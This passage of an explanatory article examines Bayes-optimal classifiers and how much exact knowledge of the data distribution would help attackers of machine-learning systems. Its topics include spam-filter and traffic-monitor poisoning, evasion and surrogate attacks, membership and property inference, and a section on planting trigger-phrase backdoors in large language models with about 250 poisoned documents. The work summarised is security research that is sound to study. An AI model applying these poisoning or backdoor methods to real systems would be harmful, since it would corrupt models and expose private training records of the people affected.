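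Ishida and colleagues found a way to remove this bias, but it requires knowing which class is more likely for each input, which is the Bayes-optimal classifier's prediction. They also proved a limit on the bias for those who lack that knowledge. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) calculated that this limit was 0.557 for a well-known image dataset with 50 labels per image, which is too large to be useful because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. They proved a new limit, which is 0.00276 for the same dataset. The new limit is smaller because the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, for m labels per input, when an input's class is fairly clear. When both classes are exactly equally likely, the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

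### Classifiers that beat the best possible error

That calculation used CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and about 50 people labelled each of its 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10H. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways, for example animals against artifacts, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the test errors of four neural networks. In all four versions, the most accurate network, a Vision Transformer, had a lower test error than the estimated minimum.

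They first suspected that the network had benefited because some CIFAR-10 test images nearly duplicate training images. They tested it on a version of the test set without these near-duplicates and on an entirely new test set. The network's error rose but stayed below the estimate.

A better explanation is that the two sets of labels follow different distributions. Each CIFAR-10 picture came from a web search for a class name and was then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken picture. A blurry animal that came from a search for "cat" has the single label "cat" in CIFAR-10, but a third of the CIFAR-10H annotators may call it a dog. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the annotators' answers, its error was equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it.

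They ran a similar test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, after collecting several labels for each test image. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and an ordinary neural network had an error of 3.85% on labels drawn from the annotators' answers. The gap of 0.37 percentage points suggests that the network makes nearly the same decisions as the best classifier for those labels, but it doesn't show that the network's probabilities are right.

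### Correcting distorted soft labels

Suppose the true posterior probability of the positive class is 2% for half of a set of images and 98% for the other half, but blur makes the share of annotators who choose that class 20% and 80%. The estimated Bayes error is then 20% instead of 2%. More annotators wouldn't help, since they would see the same blur.

Ushio and colleagues try to correct such distortions with one ordinary label per input, drawn from the true posterior. They show that using these labels to calibrate the soft labels isn't enough. Calibration adjusts the soft labels so that, for instance, 70% of the inputs with a soft label of 0.7 belong to the class. In the spam table, a soft label of 0.4 for every email is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of all mail is spam, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 40%, twice the true value.

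Their solution, isotonic calibration, uses only the order of the soft labels. It sorts the inputs from the lowest soft label to the highest and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. If five sorted inputs have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 20%. (Five inputs are far too few in practice.)

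The estimate approaches the true Bayes error if annotators rank the inputs in the same order as the true posterior, even if their percentages are wrong. The upper bound on the estimate's error shrinks like n^(−1/3) for n samples, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes about 1,000 times as much data. In simulations without other noise, the estimates were almost exact when fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. Nobody can check the order on real images without knowing the true posteriors.

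It is also hard to check the estimates themselves. Ushio and colleagues use a test called FeeBee, which replaces a known share ρ of the labels with coin tosses. This changes the Bayes error from β to

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)β

If the Bayes error is 20% and half of the labels are replaced, it should rise to 35%. The test penalises an estimator whose results leave the range this formula allows, given that β lies between zero and the error of the best known classifier. Isotonic calibration did well on most of the datasets. Beta calibration, another common method, had a penalty about eight times as large on CIFAR-10. A good score is still weak evidence about β itself, because an estimator that started from any wrong value within the range and followed the formula perfectly would get no penalty.

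Other performance measures have the same difficulty. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the method to the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two classes, which is more informative when one class is rare. If 1% of mail is spam, a filter that flags nothing has an error of 1% but a balanced error of 50%. On simulated data, their corrected estimates were close to the truth, while the uncorrected ones missed by about ten times the width of the confidence interval. Ushio and colleagues note that the true optimum can't be observed for real datasets. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers errors that are weighted unequally, and its estimators are biased when the decision threshold depends on the unknown distribution.

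### What disagreement between annotators measures

Whether soft labels approximate the true posterior depends on what the label means. If the label is the emotion that a randomly chosen reader would see in a comment, the proportion of readers who choose each emotion matches the posterior, apart from sampling error. But whether a program steals passwords is a fact about the program, so disagreement among annotators measures how hard it is for people to tell. For example, if fifty annotators all labeled a well-made phishing email legitimate, its soft label would add nothing to the estimated Bayes error, even though all fifty were wrong.

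*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers estimates the posterior far better than a single vote does. That seems right for subjective labels, but the posterior is then specific to the people who were asked. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines it relative to a population of annotators, their instructions, the context they see and the labels they can choose from. If any of these changes, the Bayes error can change too.

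Inoshita also shows how uncertain the estimates are when each input has few labels. GoEmotions, a dataset of text labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", has about 3.4 annotators per item. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated Bayes error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. Estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, and a share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

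Experts asked directly for probabilities can agree about which cases are clear but still give numbers that don't work as probabilities. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) asked three experts how likely it was that objects in images belonged to a given class. Their averages broadly matched the crowd's soft labels, but they typically gave clear cases only 0.75 to 0.85. Taken literally, these numbers would add an error of 15% to 25% for objects that hardly anyone doubts.

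Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' average scores for papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into probabilities of acceptance. They estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. These estimates apply only to predictions made from the average score, and someone who also read the reviews might predict the decisions better. The label is the conference's decision, so the estimates don't measure how often the conference accepts bad papers.

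An attacker could also pay for annotations. But even perfect soft labels for 10,000 emails would give the posterior only for those emails, and the attacker would need a model to estimate it for any others.

### Image distributions with a known Bayes error

Researchers can build a distribution that resembles real images and compute its Bayes error, instead of estimating the Bayes error of the real images. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn random numbers into images and can be run backwards, so each image corresponds to exactly one list of numbers.

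In their model, the numbers for each class follow a bell curve with its own centre, and all the classes share the same spread. One network, T, turns a list of numbers z into an image x. The probability density of an image is the density of its list z multiplied by a factor for how much T stretches or squeezes space at that point:

p(x | y) = q(z | y) × |det J(x)|, where z = T⁻¹(x)

Here q is the bell curve for class y, and J contains the rates at which z changes with x. The stretching factor is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. An image therefore has the same posterior as its list of numbers, and the images have the same Bayes error as the bell curves. The Gaussian formula derived earlier gives this error for two equally common classes. For more classes, Theisen and colleagues calculate it numerically.

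They fitted flows to 11 image datasets and compared the results with the lowest classifier errors published at the time. These are some of the figures:

| Dataset | Bayes error of the fitted distribution | Lowest classifier error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
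| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On six of the 11 datasets, a real classifier had a lower error than the Bayes error of the fitted distribution. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the one for CIFAR-10 isn't. A classifier was wrong on only 0.3% of the real test images, so the real Bayes error can't be close to the fitted distribution's 2.46%. The fitted classes must overlap much more than the real ones.

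The opposite result, on MNIST, could mean that classifiers still have room to improve or that the flow separated the digits too cleanly. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how well the fitted distribution's Bayes error approximates the true distribution's. They do find that the datasets fall in roughly the same order of difficulty whether ranked by these estimates or by the classifiers' errors, but ranking requires much less precise estimates.

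For images drawn from the flow, though, the Bayes error is known, so a classifier's excess error can be measured. Theisen and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 synthetic images and made the task harder by widening the bell curves. The networks were nearly optimal on easy versions, but their excess error grew as the classes overlapped more. Even on synthetic clothing images with the original spread, a network that was among the best on the real dataset had an error well above the Bayes error.

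Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer flows in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. Their synthetic version of AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces in three classes, has a Bayes error of 0.23%. Five kinds of network trained on 50,000 synthetic images had errors between 2.0% and 3.0%, roughly 9 to 13 times the minimum. Khorasani and colleagues report that longer training closes the gap.

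They also measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the true posteriors, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. For ResNet-18, it fell from 0.160 with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000. For a Vision Transformer trained from scratch, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Yet these two kinds of network had accuracies of 97.7% and 97.0% on the 50,000-image task, so networks with similar accuracy can differ several-fold in how far their probabilities are from the true ones.

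Khorasani and colleagues describe their flows as a synthetic world, not as an estimate of the real-world Bayes error. The generated images are visibly smoother than photographs, with 56% to 69% as much variation in texture. In such a world, a researcher can give an attacker the exact distribution. Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss have used images with known distributions to test whether the optimal classifier withstands attack. But an attacker who used the same flow to attack a classifier of real photographs would have only an approximation of the photographs' distribution, and its quality would be unknown.

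### Classifying with a generative model

A generative classifier is a direct attempt to build the Bayes-optimal classifier from an estimated distribution. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model of the inputs in each class, P(x | y).
2. Estimate how common each class is, P(y).
3. For a new input, multiply the two for every class.
4. Choose the class with the largest product.

Naive Bayes follows these steps with a very simple model of the inputs. Most neural-network classifiers skip the first three steps and learn the posterior, or just the decision, directly.

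Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the simple model with a neural network that generates an image from a hidden code. Many codes could have produced a given image, so the classifier samples ten for each class and averages the results to approximate P(x | y). They found these classifiers more robust to the attacks tested than networks that learn the posterior directly. However, most of their tests used handwritten digits or only two kinds of photograph, airplanes and frogs. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, two of their fully generative classifiers were right less than half the time on unaltered images. A much larger generative model reached 72.4% accuracy.

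A model can describe images well and still classify them badly, because most of an image's probability depends on details that have little to do with its class. The flow that Theisen and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 gave images an average log-likelihood of about −7,430. If a generative classifier has a separate model for each class, and one model's log-likelihood is off by a thousandth of that amount, the odds between that class and another change by a factor of about 1,700.

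Diffusion models, which many image generators use, have made generative classifiers much more accurate. A diffusion model learns to recover images from noise. To classify a picture, the program adds random noise to it and runs the model once for each possible class, with that class as an input, to predict the noise. If the picture shows a cat, the prediction should be better when the input class is "cat" than when it is "truck". The program repeats this with many samples of noise and picks the class with the smallest average error. This approximates Bayes' rule with equally common classes, because the prediction errors, suitably weighted, give a lower bound on log P(x | y).

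In 2023, Alexander Li, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported an accuracy of 79.1% for a diffusion classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The best conventional classifiers, some of them trained on far more data, were already above 90%. The same year, Huanran Chen and colleagues built a diffusion classifier for CIFAR-10 that kept an accuracy of about 76% when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This classifier alters each image to make it more probable under the model before classifying it, so part of the robustness may come from that step rather than from Bayes' rule. Neither result shows that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. The classifiers are also slow because they run a large network many times for each class.

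### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A generative model that has learned the distribution should give a very low likelihood to inputs that never occur in it. Li and colleagues used this idea to detect attacks by rejecting images with a low likelihood. But in 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

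Part of the reason is that in high dimensions, the points with the highest density can be ones that almost never occur. For example, if 3,072 independent numbers are each drawn from a standard normal distribution, their joint density is highest when all of them are zero. But a random draw almost always lies about 55 units from that point, because so many small deviations add up. The log-density at zero is about 1,536 higher than at a typical draw. Pictures of house numbers are smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10's photographs, and they seem to be a similar case of high density but low probability. The models rarely generate anything like them because there are far fewer such images than ordinary ones.

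A model can therefore produce convincing samples, and even be close to the true distribution in total variation distance, while assigning badly wrong densities to particular inputs. This matters more in security than elsewhere because an attacker chooses the inputs. Li and colleagues suggest also rejecting inputs whose likelihood is suspiciously high. That would catch the house numbers, but an attacker could look for an unusual image whose likelihood is neither too high nor too low.

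### TabPFN and the best prediction under a prior

Spam filters, fraud detectors and credit models often work with tables instead of images. TabPFN, a neural network that Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, makes predictions for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. It is called a foundation model because one trained network works for many tables.

The developers trained it on about 130 million synthetic tables. For each table, a program picked a random rule for generating data, used it to produce the table and hid some of the labels. The network learned to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the table. On real data, it takes the labelled rows together with the new ones and predicts the missing labels without further training.

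A network that did this perfectly would compute

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D)

where D is the labelled table and θ runs over the possible rules. Each rule's prediction counts in proportion to how plausible the rule is, given the table and the program's way of picking rules. That way of picking rules is the prior. So TabPFN approximates the best prediction under an assumed prior, not the prediction of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

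The difference would remain even if the network made no errors. In the earlier example of Bayesian learning, a learner that had seen one legitimate email with both features put the chance that the next such email was spam at one third, although the true figure is 57%. After seeing 700 such emails, 400 of them spam, a learner with the same prior would put the chance at 57%. The extra data brought the prediction close to the truth, and with that much data the prior hardly matters.

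A well-chosen prior can greatly reduce the data needed to make good predictions, which is why TabPFN does well on small tables. But a prior can't supply facts about a particular population that are in neither the prior nor the sample. An attacker with a few hundred emails could use TabPFN to build a good surrogate classifier, and so could the defender, but both would still have only an estimate of the true distribution.

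## What the distribution would add to an attack

An attacker who knew the exact distribution could work out the most probable label of any input, use the Bayes-optimal classifier as a stand-in for the one under attack, and check whether an altered input would look ordinary. Real attackers have only estimates of the distribution, and how much they lose depends on how they would use the exact probabilities. Even the exact probabilities wouldn't show where the deployed classifier makes mistakes, unless it is so close to optimal that the Bayes-optimal classifier makes nearly all the same ones.

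### Labels for intercepted inputs

A spammer knows that their own message is spam, but someone who intercepts and alters other people's inputs before they reach a classifier may not know the true labels. Miller and colleagues point out that work on evasion attacks assumes the attacker does know them. Without the labels, an attacker may change a decision that was already wrong and so correct it.

Suppose an interceptor can make the filter trained on ten emails flag or pass any message, without changing whether the message is spam. The filter classifies 78% of mail correctly, so an interceptor who reverses every decision makes it wrong 78% of the time. An interceptor who knows the distribution can raise that to 80%. The filter passes emails with both features, but 57% of them are spam, so this interceptor leaves those decisions alone.

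With two labels, reversing every decision of a classifier g gives an error of 1 − error(g), while always forcing the less probable label gives 1 − Bayes error. The difference is g's excess error, which is 2 percentage points here. Knowing the distribution therefore helps an interceptor most against a poor classifier. Against a nearly optimal one it adds almost nothing, because the classifier's own decision is already close to the best guess of the label. (Encrypting messages in transit would stop both interceptors.)

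### The optimal classifier as a surrogate

An attacker who can't see the deployed classifier can plan against g\* and hope that the two make the same decisions. The formula for excess error limits how often they differ. Each input on which they disagree adds its probability times |2η(x) − 1| to the excess error, so if that factor is at least m for every input,

share of inputs on which they disagree ≤ excess error / m

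In the spam table, m is 1/7, the value for emails with both features. An excess error of 0.02 therefore allows disagreement on up to 14% of mail, and the filter trained on ten emails reaches that limit. If the more likely label always had a probability of at least 95%, m would be 0.9, and the same excess error would allow disagreement on only about 2% of inputs.

This bound applies to unaltered inputs. An evasion attack can produce inputs that almost never occur naturally, and a classifier can label those inputs in any way without affecting its error rate. Only experiments can show whether an attack planned on one classifier transfers to another.

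Miller and colleagues ran such an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a surrogate network on a larger network's answers to queries and designed attacks on the surrogate. More than 80% of the attacks also made the larger network choose a wrong class, and 56% made it choose the particular wrong class the attacker wanted. The surrogate had learned from the larger network itself, so these figures don't measure how well an attacker who knew only the population would do.

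Miller and colleagues review a defence that is more relevant to that question. It adds random noise to a classifier's weights, so that an attacker's queries don't all reach the same classifier. On some datasets this reduced the success rate of evasion attacks only from 80% to 65%. They explain that the noisy classifiers remain accurate, so the attacker still gets mostly correct labels. The attacker then learns mainly what accurate classifiers have in common, which depends on the distribution. This suggests that g\* would often be a decent surrogate.

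An informed attacker who also knows the learning rule and the size of the training set can calculate how likely a trick is to work. By the earlier figures, adding "invoice" to link-only spam works 35% of the time against a filter trained on 50 emails, but only 0.01% against one trained on 5,000. As the training set grows, the filter approaches g\* and the attacker can predict it with more confidence. A spammer who can send one test email and see whether it gets through doesn't need these calculations.

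### Inputs that look ordinary

Some defenders pair the classifier with an anomaly detector that rejects unusual inputs. An attack then has to cause a mistake and escape detection. Miller and colleagues found that success peaks at a moderate size of change, because larger changes make a mistake more likely but are easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector succeeded at most about 13% of the time, compared with about 25% for one who knew both.

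The density P(x) would help an attacker see which changes stand out. One published attack on images of handwritten digits left stray white specks. Counting the separate white regions in an image ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time. Queries can also expose an attacker. Some methods for copying a classifier send it inputs drawn uniformly at random, and an email containing a random half of a 1,000-word vocabulary doesn't look like a real email.

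Ordinary samples would solve much of this problem, though. An attacker with a few thousand real emails can see what normal messages look like and use those emails as queries. The attacker also couldn't work out from the exact density what the detector measures. The detector in the CIFAR-10 experiments looked for unusual activity inside the network, and two images that are equally probable in the population can produce different activity. A defender can also choose at random among several detectors, so that even an insider can't know which one will check a given input.

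### Poisoning a spam filter

Poisoning gives a more direct comparison between attackers who know more about the data and those who know less. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that gives every word a spam score and combines the scores of the words in a message. To make the filter block legitimate mail, their attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Once the filter is trained on these messages as spam, the scores of those words rise.

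They represented the attacker's knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. An attacker who knows nothing gives every word the same probability. An attacker who knows exactly what the next email will contain gives its words a probability of 1 and all others 0. An attacker who knows how often each word appears in the victim's mail, which is part of what an informed attacker would know, falls between these two.

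Knowing the distribution helps an attacker against this filter only if the attack messages have to be short. Adding a word to an attack message never lowers the expected spam score of the next email, and words don't affect each other's scores. Without a length limit, the best attack therefore includes every possible word, whatever their probabilities.

The experiments used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attackers had either a dictionary of 98,568 English words or the 90,000 most common words in Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. With either list, about 100 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The shorter Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings that people use in real email. Huang and colleagues add that an attacker with more detailed information about word frequencies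 can choose a smaller list that works at least as well.

Choosing that list involves a trade-off. A rare word appears in few training emails, so a few attack emails can change its score a lot, but the next legitimate email is also unlikely to contain it. An attacker who knew the word frequencies could balance these two effects. Nelson and colleagues expected that one could use the frequencies to derive the best attack of limited length, but left this to future work.

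An attacker can also benefit from knowing some of the words in a particular email. Suppose a contractor wants a competitor's bid to go to the spam folder. The contractor can guess some of its words, such as the competitor's name and products. In tests on 20 target emails, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the emails. The joint distribution would supply only part of this knowledge, since it shows how often words appear in bids generally, not which words are in a particular bid.

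More knowledge also made the attack harder to detect. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that measures how each new message changes the filter's accuracy on other mail and rejects messages that lower it too much. In a small test, it caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against messages aimed at one future email, because they barely reduce the filter's accuracy on other mail.

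An attacker who knows the distribution can also tell which decisions are easiest to change. Suppose a filter uses the two features of the spam table and gives each feature vector its most common label among 500 emails. On average, 40 of the emails with both features are spam and 30 are legitimate, so adding 11 false examples labelled legitimate would reverse the filter's decision. For emails with only a link, the averages are 120 spam and 30 legitimate, so it would take 91. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds that a similar prediction is possible for real models without the true probabilities, because the way a model's predictions develop during training on clean data helps distinguish inputs that are easy to attack from those that are hard. An attacker with similar data could observe this by training their own model.

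### Poisoning a traffic detector

Huang and colleagues compare attackers with three levels of knowledge in an attack on a network monitor. The monitor learns how traffic volumes on the 54 links of a large network normally vary together, and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern. The attacker sends junk traffic while the monitor is learning, so that it treats large swings along one route as normal and misses a later flood of traffic.

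An uninformed attacker adds junk at random. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on the one link where the junk enters, and a globally informed attacker knows all present and future traffic. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of floods. The locally informed attacker raised this to 28% by increasing the average traffic on the links by 10%. So an attacker who saw only a small part of the network could do a lot of damage.

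None of these attackers matches one who knows the distribution. Such an attacker would know how traffic on all 54 links usually varies, which is more than a view of one link provides, but not how much traffic each link will carry on a particular future day. An attacker with limited knowledge can also make up for it by acting gradually. When the locally informed attacker started with a little junk traffic and added more each week, the monitor gradually learned to accept it. Increases of 5% or 15% a week made the monitor miss many more floods within a few weeks.

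### What a blind attacker can already do

Beatson and colleagues study a blind attacker, who doesn't know which member of a family of distributions is the true one. The learner receives a mixture of genuine and fake examples, and the attacker chooses the fakes so that the mixture looks much the same whichever distribution is true. Any learner then needs more data to tell the distributions apart, however much computing power it has.

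An attacker can do harm while knowing little about the true distribution. Suppose an online service wants to estimate the share of its users who have an infection, and half of the records it receives are fair coin tosses, which an attacker can send without knowing that share. (This is equivalent to the clinic's survey described earlier, because sending the truth half the time and a coin toss otherwise gives the true answer with probability 3/4.) If 1% of users are infected, 25.5% of the records will be marked "infected". A service that knows about the coin tosses can correct for them, but the correction magnifies the random error, so the service needs about 77 times as many records to get the same precision as it would without them.

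An attacker who knew that the infection was rare could mark all the fake records "infected". The service would then need about 101 times as many records as it would without fakes, assuming it knows how the fakes are marked but doesn't treat the attacker's choice as a clue that the infection is rare. The attacker's knowledge would matter more if the service didn't know about the fakes. Its estimate would then be 49.5 percentage points too high, compared with 24.5 points if the attacker marked the fakes by coin toss. In both situations, the attacker only has to know that infections are rare, not exactly how rare.

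### Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through its training data, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

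The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In experiments on later stages of training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

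The attacker in this work has to place a fixed number of documents in the training data, but doesn't need to know the distribution of the rest. This is probably because a trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean examples give almost no evidence about what should follow it. Even a learner that was Bayes-optimal for the poisoned data would follow the poisoned examples when the trigger appears. The attacker needs a phrase that is rare in ordinary text, which most people could come up with.

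Threat models from 2026 vary widely in what else they give the attacker. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) has the clean training set but knows nothing about the victim's model or how the victim trains it. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives the attacker the training data, the model's design and its parameters at every training step, so that its guarantees cover an attacker who adapts during training. Both give the attacker the training sample, which is usually more useful for poisoning than the distribution it came from, because the victim's model learns from the sample.

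*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses an exact distribution, in which the clean data form two Gaussian classes with opposite centres. This lets the researchers calculate how visible a trigger has to be when an attacker corrupts a given share of the data. The researchers need to know the distribution to do this calculation, but the result can describe an attacker who doesn't know it.

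### Membership and the typical loss

Privacy attacks depend more directly on the distribution. To tell whether a model was trained on a record, an attacker has to know how a model that wasn't trained on it would respond. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (*White-box vs Black-box*, 2019) derive the best possible membership attack for an attacker who knows the distribution and the training procedure. They assume that training is partly random and ends at a given set of parameters with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the total loss on the training set and T measures how random the training is.

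Suppose a record is equally likely to be in the training set or not. For a given set of other training records, the probability that it is in the set is then

σ((τ − ℓ) / T)

where ℓ is the model's loss on the record, τ is the typical loss on it among models trained without it, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The attacker averages this over the possible sets of other records.

For example, suppose T is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The odds of membership are then the target model's probability divided by the average probability from models trained without the record. If the target gives "spam" a probability of 80% for a spam email with both features, and models trained without that email give it 57% on average, the odds are 0.80 to 0.57, which is a 58% chance of membership. Suppose the target and the other models all give "legitimate"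 a probability of 88% for a legitimate email with neither feature. The target's loss is lower on this email than on the spam email, but the chance of membership is only 50%, because models trained without the email give its true label the same probability.

Under these assumptions, the attacker needs nothing from the target except its loss on the record, so a white-box attacker has no advantage over one who can see only that loss. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) cites this result as one reason to consider only black-box attacks. The result assumes that training is equally likely to produce any two sets of parameters with the same total loss, but real training procedures may favour some such sets over others.

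The distribution affects the attack through the threshold τ. Nobody can calculate τ exactly for a large model, even if they know the distribution, so Sablayrolles and colleagues approximate it. The crudest approximation uses one threshold for all records, much like an earlier attack by Yeom and colleagues. Better approximations estimate a separate threshold for each record.

Later attacks estimate τ or something like it with shadow models, which an attacker can train on samples. LiRA, the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compares the distribution of a record's loss among models trained with the record and among models trained without it. RMIA compares the record with others drawn from the population. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) developed BASE, which approximates the Bayes-optimal rule directly, in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*.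 BASE matched or beat both earlier attacks with much less computation, and they proved that RMIA is equivalent to BASE with one particular setting of RMIA. None of these attacks requires the probabilities themselves. An attacker who had them could generate as many training sets for shadow models as they liked, but would still have to train the models.

An attacker who knows every training record except one is in a stronger position than one who knows the distribution, because they don't have to average over the other records the model might have learned from. Differential privacy protects the last record even against this attacker.

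### Inferring a property of the whole training set

In property inference, the attacker wants to know how common something is in the training data, such as what share of a company's emails are negative in tone. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) shows that an attacker who contributes some of the training data can make a classifier reveal this. The paper's theory assumes that the learner produces a nearly Bayes-optimal classifier, so the attack works because the victim is good at learning.

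The attacker contributes a share p of the training data, consisting of records that have the property and all carry label 1. Let t be the share of the other records that have it. For an input x with the property, the posterior in the combined data is

[p + t(1 − p) P(1 | x)] / [p + t(1 − p)]

The contributed records outweigh the genuine ones and push the posterior towards 1 if the property is rare, but have less effect if it is common. Suppose p is 10% and the attacker wants to know whether t is 30% or 70%. An input with an original posterior of 40% moves to 56% if t is 30% and to 48% if t is 70%. A Bayes-optimal classifier for the combined data labels the input 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the attacker can tell from the label which value of t is correct.

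This works only for inputs whose original posterior is between about 32% and 42%. An attacker who knew the posteriors could find these inputs immediately. Chase and colleagues give their attacker only samples of records with and without the property, so the attacker has to estimate the posteriors by training many models and measuring how often they disagree. They tested the attack on census records and company emails, using logistic regression and neural networks instead of ideal learners. With 9% to 10% of the data poisoned, the attack distinguished between two possible frequencies of the property, such as 30% and 70%, more than 90% of the time.

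One of the properties was a random feature added to the data, unrelated to what the classifier was supposed to learn. An earlier attack that inspected the model's parameters but didn't poison the data did barely better than guessing on this property. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee protection against the poisoning attack, because it protects individual records and the attack extracts a fact about the dataset as a whole.

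### Reconstruction and what the attacker already knew

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the training records. Many training sets can produce the same model, and *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* gives a simple example. A straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is identical to one fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2), so nobody can tell from the line alone which points produced it. An attacker who knew that the population contained no point at (2, 2) could rule out the second set.

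Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, argue that judging an attack requires taking into account what the attacker knows about the distribution. They consider a program that pairs up the bits of each record and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. For a record of 40 random bits, the program publishes 20 facts. About a million possible records fit those facts, so an attacker can't expect to guess more than half of the bits correctly. But if the attacker knows that the population consists of 1,000 particular records, usually only one of them will fit, and the attacker recovers all 40 bits.

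Whether the program leaked that record is debatable, since the attacker already had it on a list of 1,000. Kaplan and colleagues propose that an attack should count as extraction only if the attacker knew little about the record beforehand. In their definition, the true distribution is drawn at random from a set of possibilities, and the attacker knows only the set. A program is safe if the attacker's output is hardly more likely to match a record in the training set than one in a fresh sample from the same distribution. They prove that in some settings where every accurate learner allows membership inference, a learner can still prevent extraction in this sense.

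This seems a sensible way to decide what to attribute to the model, but it is less useful to the person whose record the attacker identifies. If the 1,000 records cover everyone in a town and the training set contains only patients with an infection, identifying one record as part of the training set still reveals that person's diagnosis.

Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, instead let the attacker design the distribution, as a uniform choice from a list of candidate records. The attacker then applies a membership test to every candidate. For a training set of 100 records and a failure probability on the order of 1%, the list has a million entries. The test's false-positive rate has to be around one in 100 million, or the test would pick out records that weren't in the training set. With such a test, the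 attacker recovers a large part of the training set.

They also extend the attack to distributions with far too many possible records to list, for a class of learning problems called stochastic convex optimisation. For these problems, they prove that any learner that is accurate on every distribution is open to reconstruction on at least one. The theorem requires the number of features to be on the order of the eighth power of the number of training records, or about 10¹⁶ features for 100 records.

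Levi and Dagan prove that in this setting the attacker can use fresh samples instead of knowing the distribution's exact average. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the quantities involved, but it can still be large. With 100 training records and 10¹⁶ features, their bound requires at least on the order of 100 million samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. The attacker also designed the distribution and so still knows its general form. The result therefore shows only that samples can replace knowledge of the exact average.

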